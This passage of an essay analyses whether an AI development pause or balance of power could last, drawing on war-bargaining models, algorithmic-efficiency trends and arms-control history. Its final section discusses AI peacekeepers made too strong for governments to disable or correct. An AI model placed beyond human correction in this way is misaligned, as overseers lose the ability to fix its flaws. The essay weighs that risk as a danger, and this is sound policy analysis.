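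The survey also found that overwhelming strength alone doesn't keep a power dominant. The power also needs some legitimacy, shared institutions and restraint. Chinese rulers, for example, mostly left Korea, Japan and Vietnam to govern themselves and accepted tribute instead. An AI-based regime might not need any of this, because its machines would not refuse to cooperate.

The historical record probably makes a balance of power look safer than it would be with advanced AI. Suppose a balanced world has a 1% chance each year of falling under one power, and a dominated world has a 1% chance each year of becoming balanced again. In the long run, the world would spend half its time in each condition, which roughly matches the survey. If AI made domination permanent and nothing else changed, the chance that one power had taken over would be 63% after 100 years and 95% after 300.

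### Why fast changes start wars

A balance can also end in a war that neither side wanted. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why a state might attack a rival that is about to become stronger, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is.

Suppose a declining state and its rising rival are dividing something worth 100 a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Fighting now is therefore worth 48 to it, which is 60% of the remaining 80. If it waits, its rival's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70%. The rival could then expect 56 from a war, so it can demand that much and leave the declining state only 44. The declining state attacks now because 48 is more than 44.

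Both states would have done better with a deal. The rising state could expect only 32 from a war today, so it would gladly promise to take no more than 50 in the future. But no court can enforce that promise once the rising state is stronger, and the declining state knows this.

If d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, the declining state attacks when

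Δ(1 − d) > d,

as long as both care enough about the future. When war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points, and when it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. Nuclear weapons therefore make preventive war much less attractive, provided both sides expect a war to become nuclear. A government that thought it could stop at bombing a few data centres would expect much less destruction, and it might be wrong.

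A sharp speedup in AI progress would be a serious problem for parallel projects. A lead could change little for years and then open within months, as on a hyperbolic curve, and in Powell's model that sort of shift leads to war. Slower progress makes each year's shift smaller, but it may not remove the danger. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that slow but persistent changes can also cause wars, sometimes after a delay.

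Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks. If each side is much more likely to win by striking first, waiting gives the other side the advantage. Cyberattacks on AI projects could create this incentive to strike first. He also describes a cause of war that involves no change in strength. Maintaining forces that can deter an attack is expensive, and a state may prefer to fight once if it expects to save that money every year afterwards. A permanent balance between armies of machines would have to be cheap enough to maintain that no government ever preferred war to paying for it.

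Openness should help either arrangement last. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that states usually gain strength quickly by choosing to invest in weapons. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it and peace holds. If they can't, one state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the other may attack without conclusive evidence. With many parallel projects, the companies' unreleased models are a hidden source of strength. A pause with poor inspections has the same weakness, because a rumour of a secret project could start a war.

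### How better algorithms wear down a pause

Even if nobody attacks and no government withdraws, a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and means that the required compute halves about every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models.

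A hidden project with 1.5% of the compute it needs to train a dangerous model can succeed once training becomes about 67 times more efficient. The table shows how long that takes. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring, and the table also shows when those chips could do, in one year, the equivalent of a training run that takes 10²⁶ calculations today.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Hidden project with 1.5% of what it needs | 16 unmonitored chips |
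|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.4 years | 15.3 years |
| 2 | 6.1 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

These times assume that the project gets each improvement as soon as anybody finds it and that its number of chips stays constant. The AI Futures Project expects that a hidden project would need more than a decade under Plan A. In this simple calculation, that would require efficiency to grow by at most about 50% a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a doubling each year, so the plan's limits on new algorithms would have to work very well.

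A strict cap on training might slow the erosion by itself, because some improvements matter more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. At the slower rate, the hidden project in the example would need about six and a half years instead of three and a half. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so later progress at that size was even slower.

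The evidence for this is thin. As Epoch AI notes, the underlying study ran experiments of up to 10¹⁸ calculations and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers less support for caps. It checked how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits and concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

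If Forethought is right, a halt gains more than Plan A does. A halt keeps training runs small, so many improvements stay hard to find or hardly worth using. Plan A would let runs grow from about 10²⁶ calculations to 10³² by 2035 while aiming to hold back new algorithms. Forethought expects holding them back to be difficult, because a method that helps more at a larger scale is also easier to notice there.

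Better data is another way around a limit. Epoch AI thinks data improvements, including distillation (training one model on another's outputs), may explain much of the recent progress. In one early case, developers used distillation to keep 97% of a language model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. A hidden project could distill any model that remained legal. This would help the project catch up with the legal frontier with little compute, but would not by itself take it past that frontier.

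Barnett thinks a pause would last more than a few months only if governments restricted research. Restrictions on human researchers would stop working if AI could do the research, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. A pause that starts before AI can do research should therefore last longer than one that starts after. In the Plan A story, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming. One of the story's authors, in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, thinks an earlier start would make hidden projects less dangerous.

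### What arms control suggests

Arms control treaties have lasted anywhere from a couple of years to more than half a century. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before it collapses or before chips and algorithms improve so much that anyone could hide a dangerous project.

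The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better. It has been in force since 1970, and a treaty with a 5% chance of failing each year would have had only about a 6% chance of lasting this long. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. This is encouraging, although North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. People who look for precedents also tend to remember the treaties that survived.

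The ban on biological weapons has survived for a similar time but has not always restrained its members. It took effect in 1975, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit to the programme until 1992. By then, one of the treaty's most powerful members had been breaking it for 17 years. Breaking a pause on AI for less than two years could be enough to gain a decisive lead.

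In *d/acc*, Buterin draws the general conclusion that "not advancing is unstable". He argues that unless a government is totalitarian, people will find plausibly deniable ways to advance, and whoever cheats the most will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some areas, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but thinks it can't work forever. This is a good argument against planning for a permanent pause, but a weaker one against a pause of ten years. Buterin's own soft pause would last only a year or two, and he thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

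AI is also more tempting to develop than the weapons these treaties cover, because a better model could make its owner rich right away, while an unused missile earns nothing. Companies would lobby to end a pause, and Barnett worries that opposition will grow as people come to depend on AI. He would let people keep using existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous. This should make a pause easier to sustain, since voters would be giving up future improvements rather than tools they already use.

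### Stopping once one coalition can keep the peace

Matolcsi would prefer countries to pause AI soon and carry on developing in the ordinary way. If they don't, he proposes that they at least stop once one country or coalition can overpower all the others, because the usual excuse for racing, that a rival might get ahead, would no longer apply. He hopes the coalition would be as broad as possible and reach that position by treaty, but he would want it to stop even if it got there by winning a war.

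He thinks keeping the peace would take AI roughly as capable as a large population of human geniuses, which is far below the limits of what is possible. The AIs would have the narrow job of stopping anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stopping the major powers from invading one another, until some agreed condition was met. Aligning AIs well enough for this seems much easier to him than aligning a superintelligence. A peacekeeping AI would only have to remember its orders and stay within them, while an AI that designs its own successors has to pass on its values repeatedly, to minds that people understand less each time.

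One reader argued that if the AIs are trustworthy enough to hold all military power, they are trustworthy enough to decide whether to build something smarter, and if they aren't, the world is already lost. Matolcsi answered by comparing the AIs to the average researcher at an AI company. He thinks an army of such people could keep the peace under good checks and balances, but he would be much more afraid of letting them design the minds that shape the rest of history. This distinction is sensible, since people trust police officers with guns without trusting them to rewrite the constitution.

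But a government that changed its mind could not dismiss this police force. Matolcsi says that for real stability, the AIs must be too strong for a major power to disable them and leave the deal, which means people could no longer fight them off. The arrangement would be a singleton in matters of war and AI. It would need a failure risk of only about 0.1% a year to have a 90% chance of lasting a century. Copies of one model could all share a flaw, and nobody would be able to correct it.

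The other danger is that the pause never ends. Rulers without rivals might care more about keeping their position than about improving the world, and a reader thought this likely if those rulers resembled today's political and company leaders. Matolcsi suggests setting deadlines in advance. AI development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship to colonise another star system might leave after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it. The high threshold makes stagnation less likely, but development would resume even if 79% of people voted to wait.
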